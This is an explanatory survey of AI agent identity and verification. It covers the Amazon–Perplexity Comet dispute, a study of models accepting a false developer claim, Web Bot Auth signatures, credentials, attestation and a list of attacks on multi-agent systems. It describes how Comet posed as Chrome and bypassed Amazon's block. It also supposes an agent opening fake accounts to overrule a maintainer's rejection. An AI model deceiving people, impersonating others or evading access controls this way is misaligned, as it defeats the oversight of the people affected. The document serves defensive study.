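The best-documented dispute over an agent's identity concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop for its user. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), a court filing in support of Perplexity, describes how Comet works. An ordinary browser and the assistant run on the user's computer, while the AI models run on Perplexity's servers. The assistant sends the servers information about the page on the screen and receives instructions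 on what to do next. According to the brief, only the browser communicates with Amazon, and it does so from the user's computer with the user's login, so the visit looks to Amazon as if it came from the user.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer dated 31 October 2025, gives Amazon's version of its dispute with Perplexity. By that account, Perplexity placed orders in 2024 through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and agreed to stop when Amazon objected. In August 2025, Amazon found the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser operating in customers' accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant, as Amazon's Conditions of Use require, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed the block.

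Amazon sued in November 2025. Its complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, says that the assistant "covertly poses as a human customer". Amazon says it wants a label partly for security, because an attacker can take control of the assistant by placing text on a web page, and Amazon wants to know which accounts are exposed. It also complains that the assistant spoils the shopping experience. That objection is partly commercial, since an assistant can skip the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display. A label would therefore help Amazon both to manage a real risk and to shut out a competitor.

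Perplexity answers that a browser working for its user needs no separate label. In its appeal brief, as reported in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, it states that Comet's user-agent string is substantially the same as those of Edge, Brave and Opera, and that no law requires a particular one. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Edge and Opera normally add their own names to the end of the string, so sites can tell them from Chrome. Perplexity also argues in the brief, as quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, that when someone visits Amazon with Safari, nobody thinks Apple is the visitor.

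In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its Comet assistant from shopping on Amazon while Amazon's lawsuit continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, which applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that they did not decide whether Comet is more like Safari or more like a human shopper. They did not need to, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

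Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

The ruling does not settle whether Comet's string was false or whether Perplexity has to change it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers, but Perplexity is not a party to them. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published the article, therefore asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead.

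An earlier case suggests that contract law may be more useful than hacking law against false declarations. The data company hiQ won an appeal over whether hacking law allowed it to collect public LinkedIn profiles. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. The law firm summary *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) cites this as proof that claims not based on hacking law can succeed.

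Ropes & Gray also cite *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that bears directly on declared purpose. The Court held that a person who is allowed to see certain information does not break the hacking law by looking at it for an improper purpose. If a research agent has valid access to a database and uses the records for marketing, the database's owner probably can't rely on this law. It is less clear whether the owner can rely on it if the agent got access by lying about its purpose.

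Comet's user-agent string named Chrome, which was false. But Amazon mainly wanted to know whether a person or a program was choosing the products, and a user-agent string has no standard field for this. Adding a field for the operator would not have settled the matter, because the customer gives the order and owns the account, while Perplexity's servers choose each click. At the appeal hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, the shopping would stop, so Perplexity must be taking part. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could have put a smaller model on the user's computer, and the assistant would then work without the connection. One honest person might enter "Perplexity" as the operator and another might enter the customer's name, so a policy that depends on this field has to define "operator" first.

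### False identities that an agent could create

In these cases a person or a company chose the false name. An agent could also invent one that its operator never asked for. Suppose an honest operator tells an agent to get a change accepted into a shared software project, and the project's maintainer rejects it. The agent might then open several accounts under invented names to argue for the change.

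A rule of trusting an agent because its operator is honest would fail in such a case. Checking the operator's reputation would not help the maintainer, because the accounts would not be in the operator's name. Multiple accounts that one party secretly controls are called Sybil identities, and an agent can open them much faster than a person can.

### Models that accept a claim after testing it themselves

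A relying system might try to check a declaration by asking questions, which is easy for a language model because it can hold a conversation. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested what happens when a model questions a person who falsely claims to be one of its developers.

They first made the bare claim and asked the model to verify it from the conversation alone. Then they asked the model to write ten questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user. They gave detailed technical answers, which they had prepared outside the model from documented information about its family. Finally, they asked for a verdict. They never supplied a password, a signed statement or any other outside evidence.

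| Model | Bare claim | When asked for a test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Rejected | Refused to set one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Rejected | Set one, but only as a test of knowledge | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Rejected | Set and graded one | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Rejected | Set and graded one | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Rejected | Set and graded one | Accepted the claim |

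Three of the five models thus accepted a claim they had rejected a few messages earlier. Qwen even welcomed the supposed developer back and offered to help with the code. The check was circular because the model wrote the questions, decided what a good answer would look like and graded the answers, with no record to compare them with. Harder questions would not have helped, because an impostor can always look up or guess a convincing answer. At best, the test shows that the person knows a lot about language models.

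The models' new belief did not change what the user could access. When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether a verified developer had extra rights, both answered no. Llama still refused to reveal server names, internal addresses and passwords. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because Qwen and Mistral were only describing their own behaviour, and none of the models controlled a tool or database that it could have given the user access to. The study also covers only a handful of conversations, and Llama 3.2 is an old model by 2026 standards.

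A false verdict becomes dangerous if other software relies on it. Suppose an agent that guards medical records questions a visiting agent about its research, finds the answers convincing and writes "purpose: research, verified" in its notes. A program that later reads the notes may treat this as fact and release the records. Abbas and Xu therefore recommend that text from a model never create or change a record of who someone is or what they may do. Only a separate component that has checked outside evidence should be able to do so. The same precaution makes sense for declared purpose, where there is usually even less outside evidence to check.

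Llama also made false statements about itself. After accepting the supposed developer as genuine, it claimed to see its own settings and infrastructure. It described what sounded like a Linux server in the cloud, although it was running on a Windows computer. Abbas and Xu treat these statements as inventions, not as leaked secrets. If an operator lets an agent fill in its own profile, the profile could contain similar errors, such as the wrong country of processing, without anyone intending to deceive. It is safer to take such fields from the system's actual configuration.

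## Signatures and credentials

Abbas and Xu proposed outside evidence as a remedy for impostors. The most common kind on the internet is a digital signature, which ties a text to a cryptographic key. When an agent signs its own declaration, the reader learns which key holder made it. If a third party signs it, such as a testing laboratory or a regulator, that party vouches for the declaration, so the reader can rely on the signer's judgement and needs less trust in the agent.

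### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a method for automated programs to sign their visits to websites. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works. Suppose the haulage firm's assistant wants to fetch a traffic report from a website:

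1. The assistant's operator generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret. Anyone who has the public key can check a signature, but only the private key can produce one.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a small file, called a key directory, at a fixed path on its own domain.
3. For each request, the assistant assembles a short text. It contains at least the name of the website, the address of the key directory, a fingerprint of the key, the time of signing and an expiry time. The assistant signs this text and sends the signature with the request.
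4. The website reads the directory's address from the request, fetches the directory and picks the key with the right fingerprint. It keeps a copy for later requests.
5. The website rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has altered a signed part on the way, the check fails.

Sometimes the website can't complete the check, for example because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise treating such a request as "unverified" rather than "invalid", because an outage isn't evidence of forgery.

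A signature protects only the parts of the request that it covers. If it covers only the minimum, anyone who observes the request can reuse the signature on any page of the same website until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, recommends about one minute, according to the blog guide *web-bot-auth*. An agent can also sign the page's address, which limits reuse to that page. The signature covers the body of the request, where an agent submits data, only if the agent adds a fingerprint of the body. An agent that states its purpose in the body may therefore not have signed that statement.

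If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from the directory. But websites that have saved a copy of the directory will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until that copy expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's sample directory. The protocol has no faster way to withdraw a key.

The protocol is not yet a finished standard. Meunier and Major's text became an official draft of the working group on 1 September 2026, four months after the group's target date for sending finished specifications to the IETF's reviewers. Cloudflare and Akamai, both large operators of web infrastructure, already check the signatures in their products. Akamai lets each customer decide whether to admit, challenge, delay or block verified bots (Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*). Known Agents' *AI & Bot Traffic Trends* (November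 2025) reported that many AI agents were adopting the method. The share of agent traffic that now carries a signature is unclear, but most web requests still have none.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key from the named directory signed the request. The website can therefore recognise a returning visitor even if the operator has changed keys, because the directory's address stays the same. Signatures also protect an agent's name from impersonators. The attackers who tested stolen passwords under a consumer agent's name could not have produced that agent's signature.

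Meunier and Major write that a signature does not show who operates an agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether it has permission for what it requests. An operator can also abandon one address and start again under another.

The agent may also add and sign a statement of its intent, which makes the declared purpose harder to deny later but no more likely to be true. An earlier draft included a purpose field in its example, but this was later removed.

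A companion draft, which the working group has not adopted, now includes a purpose field. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) define a file in which an agent describes itself. In this "Signature Agent Card", which is separate from A2A's Agent Card, the agent can state what it will use the data for, whether it obeys robots.txt and how many requests it expects to make. Guerreiro and colleagues describe all of this information as the agent's own claims and tell websites not to treat it as "verified behavior".

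The same applies to a signed A2A Agent Card. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave in which a malicious agent exaggerates its abilities on its card and wins most of the available tasks without breaking any identity check. Signing the card would not have prevented this.

Guerreiro and colleagues' draft also provides for registries, which are lists of agents that a website can download. Guerreiro, Meunier and Kirazci (2025) write in *Registry*, a slide presentation of the proposal, "Lists are curated. Clients trust the maintainer." A website that admits every agent on a list in effect lets the list's maintainer decide which agents to admit.

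### A credential from issue to revocation

A verifiable credential is a signed statement by an issuer that an agent or operator has some attribute. It works somewhat like a diploma, except that software can check the signature without phoning the university. The agent that holds the credential is called the holder, and whoever checks it is the verifier. AgentDID, the system that Xu and colleagues designed, uses credentials between AI agents:

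- *Registration:* The operator creates an identifier for its agent and records it on a blockchain with the agent's public key. The agent gets a key for daily use, while the operator keeps a separate key for changing the record. A thief who takes over the agent therefore can't take over its identifier.
- *Issue:* The agent sends an issuer a signed list of claims about itself. The issuer examines them and signs a credential for those it accepts.
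- *Presentation:* A verifier sends the agent a random number. The agent returns a signed package with that number and the relevant credentials. Someone who records the package can't use it again, because the next verifier will choose a different number.
- *Check:* The verifier checks the agent's signature and the number. It then confirms that the issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers, that the issuer's signature is valid, that the credential belongs to this agent, and that it has not expired.

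Issuers also need a way to revoke credentials before they expire. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a general scheme in which a shared registry records revoked credentials, so a verifier can check it before accepting a credential. Xu and colleagues' list of checks includes expiry but not revocation. If an issuer discovered a mistake one month into a one-year credential, a verifier following that list would still accept it for the remaining eleven months.

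Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker has almost no chance of passing as another agent. The proof assumes that issuers do their work correctly, so it doesn't show that the claims in a credential are true. Cryptography can't establish which issuers are trustworthy, so each verifier has to decide that itself.

### A signed benchmark score

Xu and colleagues give an example of a credential in which an issuer certifies that an agent scored 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for AI agents. The credential also contains the benchmark's version, a link to the full report and four partial scores: 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using tools in an online shop, 0.68 for operating a computer and 0.89 for lateral thinking. The overall score is the average of these four, so the 0.68 is more informative for someone who needs an agent to administer servers.

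The issuer in this design checks the agent's claims by running the benchmark, calling each tool the agent claims to have, and testing which model the agent uses. For the model test, it sends a new prompt and looks in the answer for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the claimed model leaves in its text. But the issuer sees only the agent's answers, so a dishonest operator could forward the issuer's prompts to the expensive model it claims to use and serve its customers with a cheaper one.

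A benchmark score also measures ability, so it is of little help to a contributor who wants to keep a record away from marketers. AgentDID has a category of credentials for compliance with rules such as data protection law, and these would be the most useful for AIngram. Xu and colleagues leave these claims to suitably qualified issuers and don't describe how an issuer would check them.

The score can also go out of date. The sample credential names the agent only by its identifier and has no field for the model version or the instructions that the issuer tested. If the operator replaces the model but keeps the key, the credential still passes every check. If an operator changes the model every two months and the credential is valid for a year, then for ten of the twelve months the score describes a model that the operator has already replaced. Ramil and colleagues warn of this kind of swap,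 and add that an attacker who takes over an issuer can have it certify the new model as well.

Xu and colleagues deal with changes in an agent by testing it again at the moment of use. The verifier might ask it to summarise a text, look up the date and compute the text's fingerprint within a time limit. The two agents can also compare fingerprints of their conversation so far to check whether either has lost its memory of the exchange. These tests show that the agent is running and that its tools work, but they are poor evidence that it is still the agent that earned the score, because a much weaker model could pass them.

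An issuer could partly solve the problem by including a fingerprint of the tested software in the credential. The verifier would then need evidence of which software is running now. Alternatively, the issuer can keep the credential's term short and require the operator to report changes, but this again relies on the operator's honesty.

On an Ethereum test network, AgentDID's operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar in network fees. These fees do not cover the issuer's examination, which probably costs more if the issuer has to run a full benchmark after every change.

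### Delegation credentials

An agent's own user can also issue its credential. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a delegation credential, with which a user authorises a particular agent to do particular things. The credential identifies the agent and the user, lists the permissions and their limits, and carries a signature. A service that receives it can verify that the visitor is an AI agent acting for a specific person who has allowed the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards people already use when they let an app read their calendar or when they sign in to a site with an existing account.

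South and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a holiday. The user could paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay within budget, but the agent might make a mistake or be tricked. They suggest that the user instead authorise purchases at certain booking services, which store the card securely and enforce a spending limit. The limit holds even if an attacker takes control of the agent. This is an advantage over a declaration because the service doesn't have to rely on the agent's claims about its own restraint.

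In another example, a doctor's agent signs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary login. The portal treats the agent as a human doctor and includes a video assessment in the records, but the agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest. If a delegation credential had stated that the agent could read only text, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

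Such a credential would also have resolved some of Amazon's questions about Comet. It has separate fields for the agent and the user, so nobody has to decide which one is the "operator". Amazon could still have refused the agent access.

Web Bot Auth doesn't provide for delegation. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, a person's agent uses a remote browser, and both sign the same request. The website can confirm that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act on the agent's behalf.

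Of these tools, a delegation credential comes closest to proving purpose. If a hospital's research director authorises an agent to read drug-safety records for a named study, the credential is good evidence of what the director wanted. If the agent then collects sales leads, it has exceeded its written authorisation. But a drug company's marketing department could also issue a credential that lists "research" as the purpose, although its signature would make it accountable for that claim.

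### Domain names and legal persons

The easiest way to identify an operator is to check its domain name. A website fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection, which shows that whoever controls the domain published the key. But anyone can register a domain for a few dollars, including one that looks like a hospital's. Meunier and Major warn that the check doesn't show that the domain's operator is honest "or that it is the same party everyone knows about".

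Identifying a legal person takes longer and costs more, partly because someone has to confirm that the applicant is authorized to act for the company. The data owner then knows whom to sue and in which country. But a registered company may have no assets, and its registration is weak evidence of what it will do with the data.

A credential may not show which of these checks the issuer made. In AgentDID, an issuer may confirm who controls an agent through a trusted registry or through an identifier published on a website with a verified domain. Two agents could therefore hold credentials with the same wording, one based on company documents and the other on control of a domain. A verifier that needs a company it can hold liable has to check the issuer's rules as well as its signature.

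### Web seals that attracted the wrong sites

Issuers have their own interests, and the trust seals of the early web show what can go wrong. Leon and colleagues found that TRUSTe's seals did not help visitors pick out sites with correct P3P policies. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) asked more broadly whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one.

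He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. It entered a different e-mail address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered on test machines and looked for spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, combined these ratings with the member lists of TRUSTe and of BBBOnLine, a rival programme, for about half a million popular sites:

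| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman shows with Bayes' rule that a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

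> P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For a seal to justify more trust, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. By the counts in the table, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who understood this would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, which occurs when an offer mainly attracts the people it suits least. A site with a bad record has much to gain from looking respectable, so it will apply for a seal if the examination is easy. The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness when he compared only sites with e-mail forms or downloads. He made this comparison to check whether TRUSTe's members did worse only because they ran more complicated sites, which can fail more tests.

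The sites TRUSTe certified paid it up to $7,999 a year, and it earned nothing from those it refused. It learned of problems mainly from users' complaints and the sites' own statements. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in ten years, and that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, so it had little to lose if one was wrong.

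TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal, that every successful applicant had to make changes first, and that it had expelled a member, Gratis Internet, after complaints. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. TRUSTe said that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named had left the programme, and that a third had never been certified and was on the member list because of a database error.

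The objection about the measure has some force. TRUSTe's privacy seal did not limit how many e-mails a site could send, so a site could follow the programme's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. Edelman replies that visitors read a seal as a general sign of good conduct. Both points can be right, and people could misread agents' credentials in the same way if they take a benchmark score as a sign that an agent is safe with their data. The database error helps TRUSTe's case less, because a verifier that relied on the list would have accepted a site that TRUSTe had never examined.

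### Stricter issuers and liability

Weak certification may be worse than none, but Edelman's figures suggest that stricter certification might help. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, had about three dozen privacy rules, and required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, a business association with its own conditions. Only three of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the number of bad sites is so small and the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. In Edelman's table for sites with forms or downloads, the estimated difference is in the opposite direction.

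BBBOnLine's strictness also limited the size of its privacy programme. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the programme to new applicants. An issuer of credentials for AI agents would have a further problem, because agents change much more often than a company's privacy practices do.

Edelman therefore proposes letting people harmed by a false certificate sue the issuer for negligence. Regulators could also collect and publish complaints about certified sites. Liability should make issuers more careful, because a wrong approval would cost them more than the fee it brings in. It would probably also raise fees and lead some issuers to certify only large firms with a long record.

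For agents, the terms of liability would need to cover changes made after the credential is issued. An issuer can reasonably accept liability for what it examined, but not for a model that the operator secretly installed a week later, unless it has a way to find out. A sensible contract might require the operator to report changes to the model, instructions or data handling, and make the issuer responsible for revoking the credential promptly once it knows of them. These terms don't work well for purpose, because an examination at the time of issue can't reveal what the operator will later want to do.

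### Privacy and the burden on small operators

Meunier and Major acknowledge that signed requests reduce anonymity, including for honest people, because websites can link an agent's visits to a public identity. A key that belongs to one person's agent can be used to track that person. Meunier and Major suggest keys that stand for a company or a role, such as a news aggregator. This protects users, but the signature then doesn't identify the person behind a request.

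Delegation credentials name the user by design. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate parts of life, so that an assistant's work credential reveals nothing about its user's private affairs. AgentDID lets an agent present only the credentials that an encounter requires. Revocation checks can also leak information. If a verifier asks the issuer about a credential each time an agent presents it, the issuer learns which verifiers the agent has dealt with. Verifiers can largely avoid this by downloading a published revocation list in bulk.

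The burden on small operators depends on what verifiers demand. Signing requests takes only a key pair and a file on a website. It may even help small operators, who often can't afford the dedicated internet addresses that large companies use to identify their bots. An examination by a strict issuer would be much harder for them. A student who runs an agent as a hobby has no company to register and would have to give up the project if charged a fee like TRUSTe's.

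Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is no evidence against a visitor. But websites set their own rules, and an owner tired of bots may block all unsigned traffic. It would be fairer to match the identification required to the risk. A site with public timetables hardly needs to know who is reading them, while a hospital has good reason to require an identified legal person.

### NIST's work on agent identity

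The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to work on these questions through its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. The centre's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asks what information is essential to an agent's identity, whether it should be fixed or change with the task, and how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, from Identiverse.

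NIST has since published two blog posts on agent identity. In *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argues for a strong identity foundation for agents. In *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published on 27 October, Booth (2026) sets out design principles. The NCCoE also plans a project to demonstrate agent identification. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the responses and still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments".

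## Attestation of software and hardware

AgentDID's sample credential reports a benchmark score but does not show whether the agent still runs the software that earned it. Remote attestation can provide evidence of this. A computer measures the software it is running, and hardware that the operator cannot easily alter signs the measurement so that someone elsewhere can check it.

A signature from the agent itself would not be enough. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) gives the example of an operator that tells a regulator it runs a particular audited model, but secretly swaps the model or disables a safety filter. The agent can still produce correctly signed records of its actions.

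### How remote attestation works

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe the general architecture, which the IETF published as a common vocabulary for such systems. The attester is the system that has to show what it is running. The verifier examines the evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. In one of their examples, a healthcare system refuses to send patients' records to a computer unless it knows that the computer is in a good state. For a research agent that asks a hospital for records, the process might look like this:

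1. A protected component of the agent's server computes a hash of the software. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and it serves as the measurement.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the operator cannot read.
3. The verifier checks the signature using the chip maker's certificate. It then compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the hash that the approved software should have.
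4. The hospital receives the result and applies its own rule, for example that only the latest approved version may have the records.

The measurement usually proceeds in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the computer, which measures the core of the operating system, which can measure the agent. Each layer measures the next before starting it, so an altered layer cannot hide the change. The verifier still has to trust the bottom layer, because nothing beneath it can measure it.

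A match shows that the software is the expected version. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and someone has to decide what counts as good. An approved version that sends copies of the records to an advertiser will still pass the check.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a computer that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the operator's administrators. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprints and keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". A TEE can also attest to which program it is running.

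Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used a TEE to check one particular declaration, that a safety filter examines an agent's answers. They put the filter and a wrapper program into a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The hardware measures both, and the wrapper then loads the developer's agent, whose code and instructions stay secret. For each answer r to an input x, the hardware signs

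> (m, Hash(x, r))

where m is the measurement. A user can compute m from the filter's published code and check that this filter handled this answer. Jin and colleagues changed the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the check caught every change. The protected system was 34% slower on average. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary machine that could run the agent, mainly because everything in the TEE has to fit in memory.

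The proof concerns the filter, but it doesn't show how good the filter or the agent is. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the content filter recognised only 54% of unsafe texts. A malicious developer can also study the public code and keep trying until harmful answers get through. The researchers therefore warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the protection of several current TEEs from Intel and AMD, which also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, SecurityWeek reported. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type are out of scope for Intel's products, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for the same reason. This exclusion is a problem when attestation is used to check an operator's declarations, because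 an operator that runs its own servers has physical access to them. Attestation is more convincing when the agent runs on a large cloud company's machines, because the agent's operator has no physical access to them.

### Evidence without special hardware

Many agents send requests to a model on a provider's servers, which their operators can't attest. The three main alternatives differ greatly in cost.

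One is to replay the computation. A verifier takes a recorded request, runs it again on the declared model and compares the outputs. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calculates how much such spot checks can show. If a model passes n independent checks, then with 99% confidence the share of similar requests on which it would fail is at most

> ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

With 50 checks this is about 9%, and with 200 checks it is 2.3%. But each check requires a full run, and the verifier needs the original prompt, which may contain the data someone wants to protect.

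Replay also works poorly if the same model gives different answers to the same request. Zhou tested nine models and scored how closely repeated outputs matched, with 1 meaning identical. Scores ranged from 0.987 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. For prose, Zhou sets the pass mark at only 0.10, although outputs from different providers matched at 0.114 on average. Many substituted models would pass if this were the only measure, and the formula would then be of little use, since it only limits how often a model fails the check. Zhou adds three other measures of similarity, which should help.

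A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, for instance that a certain model produced a certain output, and it reveals nothing else. Checking it requires neither a second run of the model nor the prompt. However, these proofs take a long time to compute. Zhou puts the time for one full interaction with a language model at about 120 seconds. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a millionth of the size of a modern language model.

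The third alternative is a notarised record of the agent's call to the provider. The operator and an independent notary jointly set up the encrypted connection, so neither can complete it alone. The notary signs a fingerprint of the traffic without being able to read it. The operator can later reveal parts of the conversation and keep others hidden, such as its password for the service. The provider doesn't have to change anything.

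Grigor and colleagues compare the main methods as follows:

| Method | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Time, relative to no proof |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model in a TEE | The chip maker and the TEE | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Relaying a call through a TEE | The same, and the provider | About the same |
| Notarised record of a call | The notary and the provider | 2 to 5 times |
| Repetition by a committee | An honest majority | One run per member |
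| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics | 100 to 10,000 times |

### VET's Agent Identity Document

VET, short for Verifiable Execution Traces, is Grigor and colleagues' own system. They built it because whoever hosts an agent can change its answers or write them personally, and they cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. The centre of the design is the Agent Identity Document, which lists an agent's components and a method for checking each one. The sample document describes a trading agent with two components:

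- *The core* is the language model GPT-4o. The entry gives the exact version, the address of OpenAI's service, and the public key of the notary that will sign records of the calls.
- *The price tool* is a public service for cryptocurrency prices. The entry gives its address and identifies a committee of seven members that confirms the prices.

Each entry also contains hashes of two small functions, one that turns the agent's text into a request and one that extracts the answer. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document. If the operator replaces the model, the identifier changes, so the old agent's proofs don't carry over to the new one. To check a trade, a verifier tests the proof for every step and confirms that the steps fit together.

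Grigor and colleagues also built a working trading agent, VeriTrade, with a somewhat different choice of proofs. It fetches market data through a TEE relay because the prices are public. It calls Claude Haiku 4.5 to make decisions and uses notarised records for those calls, because the requests contain a password and may contain a confidential prompt. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with the notary and 4.2 seconds when they tried the TEE relay instead.

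Using a notary adds more delay as a conversation gets longer. In a separate test with the same model, a plain call took 1.8 seconds. With a notary, the first message took 2.5 seconds and the 32nd took 6.6. Each request repeats the conversation so far, so the notary has more to process each time. The delay hardly matters for an agent that trades once an hour, but it would annoy someone chatting with an agent.

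The proof for the core shows that Anthropic's server gave this answer to this request. It does not show which model the server ran, because Grigor and colleagues assume that providers behave as specified. The operator can also obtain several genuine answers and publish only the one it likes, or reuse an old proof, since the design doesn't yet establish when a proof was made. The document has no entry for purpose, and the operator is allowed to hide the prompt, which would probably be the best clue to it.

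### Three requirements and twelve attacks

Zhou lists twelve attacks on systems of cooperating agents and proposes three requirements that together defend against them. *Capability integrity* means that an agent's certificate contains a hash of its model and tools, so adding a tool invalidates the certificate. *Behavioural verifiability* means that others can check whether the agent ran its declared model, using a TEE, replay or zero-knowledge proof. *Interaction auditability* means that agents keep signed, linked records of their exchanges, so that any alteration can be detected.

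| Missing requirement | Attacks without a defence |
|---|---|
| Capability integrity | Acquiring a tool secretly; replacing a tool's code under the same name; giving a sub-agent too much authority; forging a chain of certificates; delegating through too many levels; pooling several agents' credentials |
| Behavioural verifiability | Substituting the model; shifting blame to another agent; planting links in the output that leak data |
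| Interaction auditability | Altering the logs; shifting blame to another agent; feeding an agent false information through its tools; planting instructions that spread from agent to agent |

Blame-shifting appears twice because defending against it requires both records and replay. If the first and third requirements are both missing, ten of the twelve attacks succeed. Zhou concludes that a TEE alone is not enough, because it meets only the second requirement. An agent in a TEE may still add a new tool from an online catalogue while its program stays the same.

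Zhou chose both the requirements and the attacks, so the fit between them is less impressive than it looks. Some of the defences also work only after an attack. The records help an investigator find where false information entered, but they don't stop it from reaching an agent. If a tool's source code is secret, the certificate covers only the tool's name, version and interface, so the maker can change what the tool does without changing the hash.

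Zhou also proves that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the evidence for every agent after it. Suppose a search agent passes its findings to a summarising agent, which passes a summary to a third agent that writes a report. If nobody can verify the summariser, even a perfect proof for the report shows only that the third agent correctly processed a summary of unknown origin.

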